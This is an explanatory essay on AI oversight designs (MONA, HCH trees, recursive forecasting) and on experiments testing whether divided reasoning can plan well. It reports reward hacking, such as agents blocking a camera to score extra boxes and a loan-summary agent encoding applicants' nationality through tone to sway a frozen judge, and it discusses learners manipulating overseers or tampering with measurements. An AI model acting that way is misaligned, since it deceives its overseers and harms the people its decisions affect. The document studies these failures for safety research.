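Both theorems also measure success by the task's own reward, which may be faulty. In Camera Dropbox, the best policy for the faulty score is to block the camera and push in both boxes. Approval that was ideal for that score would therefore teach a MONA agent to cheat. The researchers avoided this by calculating approval from a different score, which gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for each further box. Similarly, the hospital's tree has to forecast whether nurses will have the right records, not whether the project's progress report will look complete.

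### Choosing the size of a step

MONA removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps, so its protection depends on what counts as one step. A step ends when the learner receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. If the learner proposed the hospital's entire twelve-month plan at once, any trick inside the plan would be a single-step hack, and MONA would not discourage it.

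Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and safely below the size at which the learner could cause unacceptable harm. There is often a natural unit, such as one turn in a conversation. A weak agent might be safe with long steps, but an agent far more capable than people might need very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

Steps can also be too small to judge sensibly. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, co-author Rohin Shah considered a computer-using agent whose steps were each about ten tokens (words or parts of words). Such an agent could do little more than click a button in each step, so Shah suggested letting it take perhaps 100 such actions per step. For the hospital, "prepare the children's ward for its switch" is probably a better step than either "send this email" or "move all the records".

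Shah would also let the overseer see the state immediately after an action. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and clicks on "Menu" instead of "Book". An overseer who sees the menu open can recognise the mistake at once. Even if the overseer carelessly approves the click, they can approve going back on the next step, because they also see everything that has happened so far. The agent might waste some clicks but would still be useful. This is a limited exception to the rule against judging by results, and it grows with the size of the step. If the step is "prepare the children's ward", the next state could already contain the results of a week's work.

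The designer also chooses the optimisation horizon, M, the number of steps whose rewards training adds up before relying on approval for the rest. MONA has M = 1, and outcome training has M equal to the length of the run. Shortening the horizon differs from lowering the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for 35% of its value, and one thirty steps away for 4%. With M = 4 and no discount, the first four rewards count in full and later ones do not count.

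That cut is incomplete when M is greater than 1. Rewards beyond one step's horizon still affect how the agent learns to act on later steps, and those actions affect the rewards within that step's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less dangerous than ordinary outcome training, but they find its effects hard to predict. A designer who wants to know where the agent's foresight comes from should therefore start with M = 1.

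### Six ways to build approval

Approval can depend on the learner's results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to a step in the hospital's move, they look like this:

| Construction | Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own plan | Hugh forecasts how he would finish the move and whether the step would help him | He rejects good steps that he could not follow up himself |
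| Forecast of usefulness | Hugh forecasts how useful the step will be if the learner continues, without seeing what it does next | He may misjudge the step |
| Stronger forecaster | Hugh asks a prediction market or a research team to forecast for him | They may foresee a high score without reporting the bad means behind it |
| Overseer finishes the task | Hugh completes the move in a realistic simulator or in reality, and the result sets the approval | The step may nudge him into completing a hack without realising it |
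| Learner finishes in a simulator | The learner completes the move in a simulator, and Hugh judges the result | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are like those of outcome training |
| Full replay | The learner completes the move in reality, and the final reward sets the approval | This is outcome training under another name |

The researchers expect the forecast of usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It lets the learner propose steps the overseer could not have planned, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. An advantage of a simulator that leaves out part of reality is that the learner has no incentive to exploit faults the simulator does not contain.

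Where an HCH tree belongs on this list depends on the question given to the top of the tree. If the question is "How would you finish the move from here, and would this step help?", the tree has to produce the overseer's own plan. If it is "How useful will this step be if the learner continues?", the tree has to forecast the step's usefulness, which makes it the better question for a learner that should improve on Hugh. But a tree can also become a stronger forecaster. If the people in charge of training cannot follow its reasons and accept its number anyway, they have the same problem as someone who relies on a prediction market. They can reduce the problem by having some copies ask how a step would achieve its benefit, as well as how large the benefit would be.

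A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested a rule for human raters that would also suit these copies. Raters should score a leap they cannot follow, even a correct one, lower than a series of steps that each make sense and reach the same conclusion. The commenter also proposed that AI debaters point out flaws in each step, such as repeating something said 50,000 tokens earlier, until a person can choose between two proposals. In a tree, some copies could take the debaters' role by looking only for flaws.

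The documents available to the tree matter as much as the question. A copy is allowed to use a report from another hospital's move or last year's log of patient transfers. But if it can also open a log of what happened after the learner's step, the approval depends on the outcome. The designer should therefore fix the set of documents when the learner makes its proposal, adding later only the immediate next state, if the overseer is allowed to see it.

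Outcomes can also influence approval more slowly, through the new examples Hugh gives the model that stands in for him. Suppose he studies the trial on the small ward before giving those examples. If he has learned why some records failed to copy, his next forecasts will be better for reasons he can explain. But if he has only noticed which of the learner's steps came before good results, and approves those steps from then on, he is manually rewarding steps for their outcomes.

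### Random errors and rolled-out results

Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox to measure how accurate approval has to be. They started with perfect forecasts from a policy that pushes in one box, then added random errors with mean zero and standard deviation ε. They tried values of ε up to 0.9, nearly the 1 point awarded for a box.

Better forecasts made the agent behave as intended more consistently. When the forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to perform well, but even with large errors there was some horizon at which it usually did the task without cheating. An agent trained without approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided cheating better than one with very noisy approval. Bad forecasts can therefore be less safe than none, presumably because random errors sometimes favour a step towards blocking the camera.

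Suppose one step is truly worth 0.5 more than another, and the overseer's error on each is normally distributed with standard deviation ε = 0.9. The overseer ranks the worse step higher about 35% of the time. If nine trees judge each step independently and the designer averages their answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.9/√9 = 0.3, and the wrong ranking occurs about 12% of the time. Averaging does not help if all nine trees leave out the pharmacy. The experiment, like this calculation, used random errors, so it offers little reassurance about blind spots that every copy shares.

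The researchers also tested approval based on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. They call this a roll-out because it plays the episode to its end. The agent no longer had a reason to cooperate with its later self, but it still had a reason to influence the frozen copy. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, so the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on nationality even though it was never mentioned.

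Two summaries by the outcome-trained agent show how tone can do this. Both described a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which leaves $355 a year. The agent called the Welsh applicant's ratio of debt to income very low, but wrote that the English applicant's margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. In the invented data, only the Welsh applicant was meant to get the loan.

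Before joining the MONA project, the commenter who proposed the debaters had considered a compromise between forecasts and results. A stronger model would take one step in a chain of reasoning, a weaker model would finish the task, and the stronger model's reward would depend on how well the weaker one did. This keeps training closer to real results, but the commenter recognised that the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a hack. The loan experiment shows that using a frozen model does not prevent this.

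A tree could make the same mistake by accident. If a copy tests a proposed step by running the rest of the move in a simulator and reports the score, the learner has an incentive to propose steps that raise that score, whatever the copies think of them. The copy should instead use the simulator to learn how something works, explain what it found, and leave the judgement of the step to people who can ask how the step would achieve its result.

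### Approval from a trained model

All the Camera Dropbox results above used approval calculated from a known good policy. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried using approval from a trained model instead, as anyone using a stand-in for HCH would have to do.

Heath first checked the original comparison against data that Farquhar's team had released. The outcome-trained agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent with perfect approval cheated in no runs and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These neural-network figures come from the original training runs, so they confirm the published result but do not independently replicate it.

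Heath built learned approval by training two simple classifiers on examples that each consisted of a time, a state and an action. One estimated the chance that the agent would go on to behave as intended, and the other estimated the chance that it would cheat. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. Heath also tried adjusting the estimates so that, for instance, events given a 70% chance would happen about 70% of the time.

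| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The best agent with learned approval did neither in about 88% of runs. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety, since an agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage a cheat that takes more steps. Heath attributes the poor performance mainly to too little training. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Most settings also had only one run. Longer training might have made the agent more useful or brought the cheating back.

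Heath's method also requires more knowledge than a real overseer would have. To train the classifiers, someone had to know which examples led to cheating, but MONA is meant to work when people cannot recognise the cheating. A model trained on Hugh's own forecasts would not need those labels. Nobody has yet reported such a test with a tree, so we don't know how much ability the learner would keep.

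### Should the decision-maker learn too?

The reader who suggested HCH had first wanted the weaker, trusted model to learn over time which of the stronger model's ideas worked. One author from Farquhar's team argued in reply that if developers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it learns to always accept the stronger model's advice and no longer limits what the stronger model can do. The author considered this objection "pretty fatal".

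The author thought, though with less confidence, that developers would probably lose some of the benefit of reinforcement learning if they left the weaker model untrained. They would also be limited to using the weaker model as the agent, while MONA can train the most capable model available.

The reader replied that if the weaker model accepted everything, every proposal would earn the maximum reward. The stronger model would then have no reason to offer clever schemes that secretly worked. It could offer impressive nonsense instead, and the weaker model would have to become more selective to succeed. Since the stronger model never receives the final reward, it can earn credit only for ideas whose value the weaker model can predict.

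This reply shows that blind acceptance is not a stable end to training, but the proposal still has a problem. Another participant pointed out that the two models could instead settle into a pattern where the stronger model suggests the actions that bring the most reward and the weaker one carries them out. The weaker model would have learned from experience which advice leads to reward, even if neither it nor anyone else understood why. The reader agreed that this would happen if the weaker model had unlimited power and optimized only for reward.

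They then discussed a compromise in which developers train the weaker model only a little. The reader hoped for plans that people would find brilliant once they saw them, instead of plans that worked for no reason anyone could see. How much training this needs depends on the task:

- If good ideas are easy to recognise, plain MONA may be enough.
- If they are hard to recognise but even harder to invent, a little outcome training might help the weaker model to judge them.
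- If they are harder to recognise than to invent, neither method gains much from the stronger model.

The other participant felt only slightly safer with a lightly trained judge than with a heavily trained one, and wanted a better reason to trust it. The reader accepted that avoiding this training altogether would be best, and described the idea as a backup in case MONA proved too weak.

Using HCH as the weaker model avoids the fatal objection because the copies do not learn from the results of the advice. They can still ask the stronger model questions or change its proposals. But if the decision-maker stays fixed, as the other participant noted, the stronger model will learn to answer their questions in advance and to propose steps that need no changes. The arrangement then becomes MONA with a tree as the overseer, which keeps both MONA's protection and the stronger model's incentive to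 make each step look good to the copies.

### Chaining forecasts over time

A practical weakness of approving long plans is that the overseer may never learn whether the forecasts behind them were any good. In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which describes a way to give a forecaster quick feedback on distant events. The method is described for a model whose only goal is to score well soon after it answers. Such a model might forecast next week's events accurately but give a polished, unreliable answer about an event three months away.

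The method breaks the long forecast into a chain. For an election on 7 November, the developers would ask:

1. **7 August:** What will you forecast on 7 September about your forecast of 7 October?
2. **7 September:** What will you forecast on 7 October about the election?
3. **7 October:** Who will win the election?

Each answer is scored against the next one, and the last against the real result. If the model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning in August, 64% in September and 70% in October, its August answer was off by 4 points and its September answer by 6. If the candidate wins, its October answer was off by 30. Each version of the model does best by forecasting the real result, because it predicts that the next version will have the same incentive.

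This closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. With no immediate reward and no discount, its rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ V(s′) − V(s) ],

where V(s) is the present forecast, V(s′) is the next one and α sets how far to adjust. If α is 0.5, the August forecast moves from 60% to 62%. Arun wants mainly to give a capable model a reason to try, while temporal difference learning usually serves to make the model more capable.

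The chain can also accumulate errors. If the model predicts that each later forecast will be 2 points too optimistic and adds 2 points at every link, three links add 6 points. The bias can grow linearly or exponentially, depending on how the developers score the answers. Training should reduce it, since the developers can correct the error at every link.

Unlike MONA, whose approval never depends on what the learner's action caused, recursive forecasting needs a real result at the end of its chain of forecasts. Without one, the model could give any answers that agreed with each other. For the bridge that has to stay open for 45 years, yearly forecasts would provide feedback after the first year, but for decades that feedback would show only whether the forecasts matched each other.

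The method is also a poor source of approval for a learner because real results settle its forecasts. Arun warns against training another system to raise these forecasts, because it may learn to tamper with the measurements that will settle them. In the shop example, an accurate forecaster would predict high recorded takings if the agent rewired the till, so a learner rewarded for high forecasts would rewire it. Even without a learner, a forecast can cause what it predicts, as when several companies read that their competitors will abandon caution and then abandon it themselves.

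Redwood's method could still help the tree by predicting facts that neither the forecast nor the learner can change. The hospital might use it to predict how many patients will arrive each week next winter, and give the copies that figure as evidence. The copies would then decide whether a proposed step makes sense for that many patients.

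## Test whether the tree can plan well enough

A carefully set up tree can still produce poor plans. The main reason to expect this is that many short pieces of thought may not add up to one long one (the capacity objection). Someone who spends three months designing a city's bus routes gradually builds a picture of the whole network. In the ninth week they may notice that an early assumption was wrong and start again with a better idea. A thousand people who each work on the routes for half an hour put in about as many hours, but none of them has that picture.

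The objection has a weaker and a stronger form. Let L(T) be the quality of the best plan one person can make in T hours, and let F(N, t) be the quality of the plan made by a tree of N copies of that person with t hours each.

- **Overhead:** F(N, t) can reach L(T), but only when the total work, N × t, is many times larger than T.
- **Ceiling:** F(N, t) stays below L(T) however many copies the tree has.

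With a 50-fold overhead, a plan that takes one person a month would take a tree of people more than four years of work. A trained model could do the same work in about 32,000 calls, which would cost $32 at a tenth of a cent each. But a ceiling on how well the tree can plan would limit both people and models. The factored cognition hypothesis amounts to the claim that there is no such ceiling for the tasks that matter.

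Rohin Shah, who co-wrote MONA, thinks the case for HCH requires that a large team of non-expert copies can be as capable as an expert. The tree doesn't have to think in the same way as one person who thinks for a long time, a comparison Shah has described as a loose intuition.

Some decisions are easy to divide into parts. To choose where to live, a person could ask one copy to check the rents in each neighbourhood and another to check how safe each one is, while other copies combine the reports and compare the best places. Planning bus routes is harder to divide, because moving one route changes how useful the others are.

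Christiano was also optimistic about hard subjects. He guessed that a tree could go from no calculus to general relativity if each copy had a day. The reader who had asked for the estimate replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would be like for people at different levels of the tree. The discussion ends without an answer. The question is hard because a copy who receives a result about curved space has only one day to learn what it means and use it.

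Alex Zhu's account of Christiano's views gives a reason to think that a tree with enough copies would eventually plan well enough. Every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones, so a person above some threshold of ability can reach it by reflecting for long enough. Zhu estimated that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in about two billion years. That is about 70 trillion fifteen-minute answers, which would cost $70 billion at a tenth of a cent each, even if no work were wasted in splitting it up.

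### What a tree could solve in principle

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) examines how hard a problem different training methods could solve if training worked perfectly. A complexity class is a set of problems that computers can solve within some limit on time or memory, which depends on the length of the input, n. A polynomial time limit grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, while an exponential one can grow like 2ⁿ.

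Hubinger assumes that the person can solve any problem that takes polynomial time, but nothing harder, and that the person can consult the model during training. A method then "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person can follow some strategy that makes a perfectly trained model always give the right answer. The person doesn't have to be able to check that answer. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* contains his corrected list, in which each class includes all those above it:

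| Class | Problems in it | Method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can solve in polynomial time | Plain imitation of a person |
| PSPACE | Those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate between two AI systems |
| EXP | Those it can solve in exponential time | Weak HCH, or approval from a person with the same kind of help |
| NEXP | Those where it can check a proposed "yes" in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
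| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program can always settle | Strong HCH |

These are lower limits, so a method might reach further than the table shows.

In the proof for weak HCH, the copies simulate a computer program. Suppose the program runs for a trillion steps. A copy receives the question "What state is the machine in at step 1,000,000,000,000, and what symbol is it reading?" The copy asks three questions about the previous step: one about the state and current symbol, and one about the symbol on each side. It then applies the machine's rules to get the answer. Other copies work out individual symbols in a similar way, and at step 0 a copy can read everything from the starting position. Each copy's job is easy, and each message is short because even a very large step number takes few digits to write.

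Hubinger's earlier proof reached only PSPACE because every copy received the machine's whole memory in its question, so the memory had to fit in a message. Strong HCH avoids this limit because pointers let the memory grow to any size.

The same example shows how far these results are from practice. The tree is a trillion levels deep, so if each copy took one second and had to wait for the level below, the answer would take almost 32,000 years, even with unlimited copies. An ordinary computer that runs a billion steps per second would finish in 17 minutes. The number of copies would also at least double with almost every level, unless the tree reused earlier answers.

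A reader of Hubinger's post objected more generally that if no physical machine can solve the hardest of these problems, nobody can build the perfectly trained model in the proofs. Arguments about how that model would behave may then not apply to the model that developers actually train. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what perfect training would lead to, just as a proof that a learning method would work with unlimited data is reassuring. But the same reader thought it wrong to equate people with polynomial time. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while a person runs out of time and patience at a particular size. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that becomes extremely hard as it grows, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that takes only polynomial time.

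Hubinger himself regards the proofs as something like analogies. They rule out one version of the ceiling by showing that the question-and-answer structure doesn't by itself prevent a tree from doing long calculations. They apply to problems that a program defines exactly, where every step has a known rule. A person planning bus routes must first work out which questions to ask, and the proofs assume that this has already been done.

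### Experiments with people

In 2018, Ought ran two kinds of experiment to test whether people could split up difficult questions in practice. It was developing Mosaic, a web application in which people answered questions by asking subquestions, as in HCH (Ought, 2018). Relay, a simpler application, let people pass their work along a chain, so that the researchers could see which strategies people invented when they didn't have to use a tree.

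In *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe the relay games, which 103 volunteer programmers played from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of math puzzles that people solve by writing programs, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

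The players started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. But the work was unevenly spread. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and some of the others might have been solvable with more turns. Because Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, they conclude only that it is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

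The records are more informative than the totals. On one problem, 41 people worked in turn, and none of them could find a mistake in a single line of code in their ten minutes. Another chain's answer was off by only 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that required no understanding of the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

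Relay's players worked in a chain rather than a tree, and each could see everything that earlier players had written. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the time lost in handing over work than about HCH as a whole. Shah expected such a loss before anyone had played. He predicted that one of the harder problems would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, though he thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible.

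In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to split up tasks to asking them to split up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees, and that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For planning, Ought's experience favours a tree that approves someone else's steps over a tree that writes the plan.

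In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and each pair of replies went to another judge, who decided between them in the same way.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. Players did not discover good strategies just by trying to win, and many of their tricks suited only music reviews. One tree was still unfinished after two months, although 22 people had completed 195 pieces of work on its 42 subquestions. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single branch and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

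The clearest measurements come from a simpler experiment by Ought (2020). Experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about each review that was either very likely true or very likely false. They supported each claim with quotations and smaller claims, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

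| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| True claims that judges accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| All decisions that were correct | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The experiment used 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Arguments clearly helped, but Ought chose the pass marks in each column after seeing the results, to make those results as good as possible. With three other pass marks for the longest arguments, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The difference between the last two columns is about two reviews, which is only weak evidence on whether a deeper tree helps.

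The judges' mistakes are relevant to planning. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. Quotations calling them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Other passages showed that they were older, but these were scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit them into one short quotation. In another case, four smaller claims each looked reasonable but left out a link that the main claim needed. Judges missed the omission because a quotation cannot easily show that something is absent. A tree that checks a plan piece by piece could miss an omission for the same reason.

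### Companies and copies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers HCH close to hopeless. A participant told him that relay players spent most of their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Goldhaber and Evans give a less harsh account, which also describes a problem that three players solved by building quickly on each other's work. Wentworth warned readers that he was deliberately giving a one-sided version of his intuitions.

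Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary companies. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. If dividing the problem worked well, the two of them together would do as well as an owner who had also studied law. He thinks they usually do much worse, and that a product designer who can program has the same advantage over a designer working with an engineer. Companies have long had strong reasons to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution.

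He thinks the difficulty arises because people in large organisations have no easy way to coordinate and explain what each of them needs, not because of bad motives, since most are honestly trying to help. An engineer in the same discussion gave an example from a previous job. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem could disappear once someone saw that the customer's real requirements were different. Ten people could design a complex device if they talked constantly and understood most of each other's work, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

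Finding many problems that divide well is not enough to meet Wentworth's standard, because a project may contain one crucial part that doesn't divide well, and the whole project fails if people mishandle that part.

One reader answered that companies achieve things that individuals cannot, partly by dividing the work. Among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when sold rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring more than the reverse, noting that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He agreed that a hundred people do more than one, but the issue for HCH is whether they can do so without any one of them taking on a large part of the task.

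Another reader, drawing on experience with programming projects, suggested that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people achieve about ten times as much as one. By this rule, the hospital's tree of 85 copies would do the work of about nine. To match one person whose output rose steadily over 85 fifteen-minute periods, the tree would need 85² = 7,225 copies. That would take about 1,800 hours of human work, but the same number of calls to a model would cost only about $7. Diminishing returns are therefore a serious objection to a tree of people but only a mild one to a tree of models, as long as the returns stay positive. The rule comes from a handful of projects with at most a hundred people, so we can't use it to predict what would happen with a million.

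Shah argued that copies differ from employees in ways that should help. They share the same aims, so they have no reason to compete for promotion. A developer who works out a good procedure for one copy can give it to all of them without extra work, while a company has to train each employee. A tree can also be far larger than any company. If each copy asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ copies.

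Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but thought that proposals should then make procedures central and test them on people. The point about size did not persuade him, since organisations tend to work worse as they grow. The researcher Wei Dai objected that economic theories of why organisations waste effort mostly assume that their members want different things, so it is unclear how much waste would remain among copies who want the same thing and work for free.

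The experience of one shared house is some evidence that much would remain. During the Covid pandemic, its members trusted each other completely but still spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They saved most of that time by charging each person a small fee for each unit of estimated risk. People who agree about their goals may still not know how much something matters to someone else, and a copy of Hugh who works on training doesn't know how much a delay would set back the copy who works on safety.

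Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do much better than one, once they had time to learn a procedure. Wentworth also expected a small team of his own copies to do well, mainly because they would not use very many copies. He added that most people probably believe their copies would avoid the usual problems, and that most of them are probably wrong.

Both sides are extrapolating from organisations of different people. Wentworth's strongest point is that some problems need one mind to hold several kinds of knowledge at once, and using identical copies does not change that. His case for a complete ceiling is weaker, because companies cannot try procedures that need thousands of identical workers.

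### Tacit knowledge and learning by trial and error

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but find it hard to put into words. An experienced planner may feel that a timetable is too tight without being able to say why. One advantage of HCH is that every copy of Hugh starts with all of Hugh's tacit knowledge. But the copies can't easily share the understanding that someone gains during the project.

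Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* describes how this would limit an overseer who approves an AI system's steps. For example, a system designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier how hot it heats its steel bolts. This could be an excellent idea, but someone who hasn't followed the design can't tell. To guide the project, the overseer has to pick out the one useful proposal from among a thousand or a million that look about as sensible. Byrnes thinks the overseer could often do this only by repeating a large part of the project.

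A tree can repeat parts of the project more easily than a person can, and pointers let it consult the full record of the design. If the record contains the important knowledge, the only obstacle is the extra work of finding and using it, but adding more copies of the human will not recover knowledge that the designer never wrote down.

Byrnes's deeper concern is that planning depends on figuring things out, which means noticing a confusion, trying something and learning from what happens. His example is a system that proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about one of the rules. The overseer cannot see whether the system is really unsure. The system may already know the answer, or may not know something that the overseer finds obvious. Training can therefore reward requests for information that look useful to the overseer, but not those that resolve the system's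 own confusion. Byrnes suspects that such a system could achieve nothing significant once the work requires it to make its own discoveries. He also worries that this argument has good answers that he did not try hard enough to find.

One answer is that hidden uncertainty is a much smaller problem when the tree writes the plan. A model that imitates Hugh gets no approval for making a request look good, and it should admit to being unsure whenever Hugh would. The copy above it can then recommend an experiment, as in the trial on one hospital ward. Wentworth, though pessimistic, said he would be a lot more hopeful about a group of copies that could run experiments.

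But learning by trial and error involves more than a few large experiments. A project manager learns from hundreds of small surprises a year, and each one slightly changes how they see the next. If each surprise meant redoing four answers in the tree, 500 surprises would take 2,000 answers, which a model could manage. The harder part is recognising each surprise, describing it and knowing which answers it affects. A person who learns on the job does much of this without noticing. If Byrnes is right to doubt that a fixed imitation of a person can keep learning, the problem is harder still, because the model could not absorb the lessons as Hugh would.

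This objection is therefore strongest for long projects in unfamiliar fields. Engineers planning the bridge can use what others learned and wrote down from many earlier bridges, and one more project would add little. But the planners of a new kind of power station may learn most of what they need to know only as they build it.

### Plans like Move 37

Byrnes uses AlphaGo's Move 37 to argue that approval rules out actions whose reasons people can't follow, so the system can never understand something about the world that its overseers don't. More thorough checks, with help from AI, would reduce this limit but not remove it. He acknowledges that the overseers may want exactly this limit.

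In principle, a tree could have justified the move without any special insight. One copy would list the possible replies, and others would list the replies to those and pass their answers back up, as in the chess example Christiano used to explain HCH. But a Go position has about 250 possible moves, so looking ahead just ten moves would take about 10²⁴ answers. AlphaGo needed far fewer because outcome training had taught it which positions tend to lead to wins. A tree would instead have to rely on human judgement, which rejected Move 37, to decide which moves deserve attention.

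How much this matters depends on the field. A hospital mostly needs to avoid forgetting things, so a plan that any experienced manager would recognise as sound is good enough. In a contest against a strong opponent, the winning plan may be one that no person would have considered. A designer who needs plans like that should not expect them from HCH.

Some plans fall between these two cases. They look strange at first but make sense after enough explanation. A tree may do better with them than a single overseer, because it can examine a proposal from many sides before rejecting it. To get that benefit, the designer has to reserve part of the budget for ideas the first copy dislikes.

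### Results from language models

Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which a language model calls copies of itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a definition that closely resembles weak HCH. The model writes until it produces a marked subquestion, then pauses. The same model answers the subquestion in a fresh context, and the first call continues with only the answer added to its text. If the calls never lead back to a final answer, the result is undefined. HCH has the same problem with endless questions. The definition does not depend on how the developers trained the model.

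*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the system stores a long text outside the model. The model then writes short programs to search the text, split it and call itself on the pieces. This lets it handle texts more than ten times longer than it could otherwise read.

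Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others on four tasks involving long texts, using GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The method's median score was 26% higher than that of a method that repeatedly summarises the text to make it fit, and 13% higher than that of the coding agent Claude Code, at a similar cost. It also scored 130% higher than another agent that could call copies of itself. The way the model accessed the text therefore mattered, as well as its ability to ask subquestions.

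These results are good evidence against a high overhead for this kind of work, but the trees were very shallow because, by default, the copies could not call further copies. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the study with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and tested deeper recursion. It found that the models made redundant calls, their answers lost the required format, and the time and text they used grew enormously. The redundant calls are like a copy in HCH passing on a question without making progress. Training may be able to remove this fault, but it is a poor sign for a tree with ten levels.

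*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies what models can learn from working this way. At each step, the model reads only the part of the work needed for the current subproblem. This could help with unfamiliar tasks, since a new problem may consist of familiar pieces. But the model can't detect a connection between two subproblems unless an earlier call included it in the question.

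A tree also has to stay accurate over many steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would have ruined it. Each call to the model made a single move. The researchers chose each move by a vote between several answers. They discarded answers with a suspicious form, such as very long ones, because these are often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. This was meant especially to reduce errors that several answers would share.

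MAKER shows that a very large number of short steps can be combined without a mistake, but the puzzle it used had two advantages that planning lacks. The puzzle was already divided into separate moves, and the instructions explained how to choose each one. Every move also had exactly one right answer, which made voting easy.

The models' training matters as much as their tasks. Developers of leading models have used reinforcement learning on checkable results since 2024. If every node in a tree is a copy of such a model, each copy may already have the foresight that HCH was supposed to replace.

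| Result | Outcome training | Was the task ready to divide? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, with GPT-5 | Yes, as part of the model's training | Largely, since the text could be cut into pieces, but the model chose how |
| *Think, But Don't Overthink* | Yes, for both models | Largely, for the same reason |
| MAKER | Probably of little importance, since each call applied a given rule | Completely |

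None of these combines a model trained only by imitation with a problem the model had to divide itself. Neither did the 2018 puzzles or the book summaries, because programs divided those tasks. The main claim behind HCH as a planner is therefore still untested, although the models needed to test it now exist.

### A test at equal cost

A designer can run a useful version of the missing test by comparing a tree with a single thinker that works for a long time. Both should use the same amount of compute on planning tasks that contain hidden dependencies. A hidden dependency is a connection between two parts of a plan that doesn't appear in any single document.

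A supplier's contract might specify that the hospital laboratory's label printer will work only with the old records system until the end of month 6, and the surgery's handbook might require a printed laboratory label before any operation. Together, these mean that surgery must not switch before month 7. If one copy plans the laboratory's move and another plans the surgery's, each could do good work and still miss this, but someone who has read both documents has a fair chance of noticing it.

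The designer could write 200 tasks of this kind, each with about 100 pages of documents. Some should have no hidden dependencies, and others two, four or eight. A program that knows all the dependencies then checks each plan. Three arrangements of the same model compete with the same budget, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write:

| Arrangement | How it spends one million tokens |
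|---|---|
| Tree | 250 calls, each of which reads up to 3,000 tokens and writes up to 1,000 |
| Long thinker | One continuous piece of work with access to every document and its own notes |
| Separate planners | Ten planners with 100,000 tokens each, who work alone and then vote on the best plan |

The test includes separate planners because a tree might do better simply by making more attempts. If the separate planners do as well as the tree, dividing the problem has added nothing.

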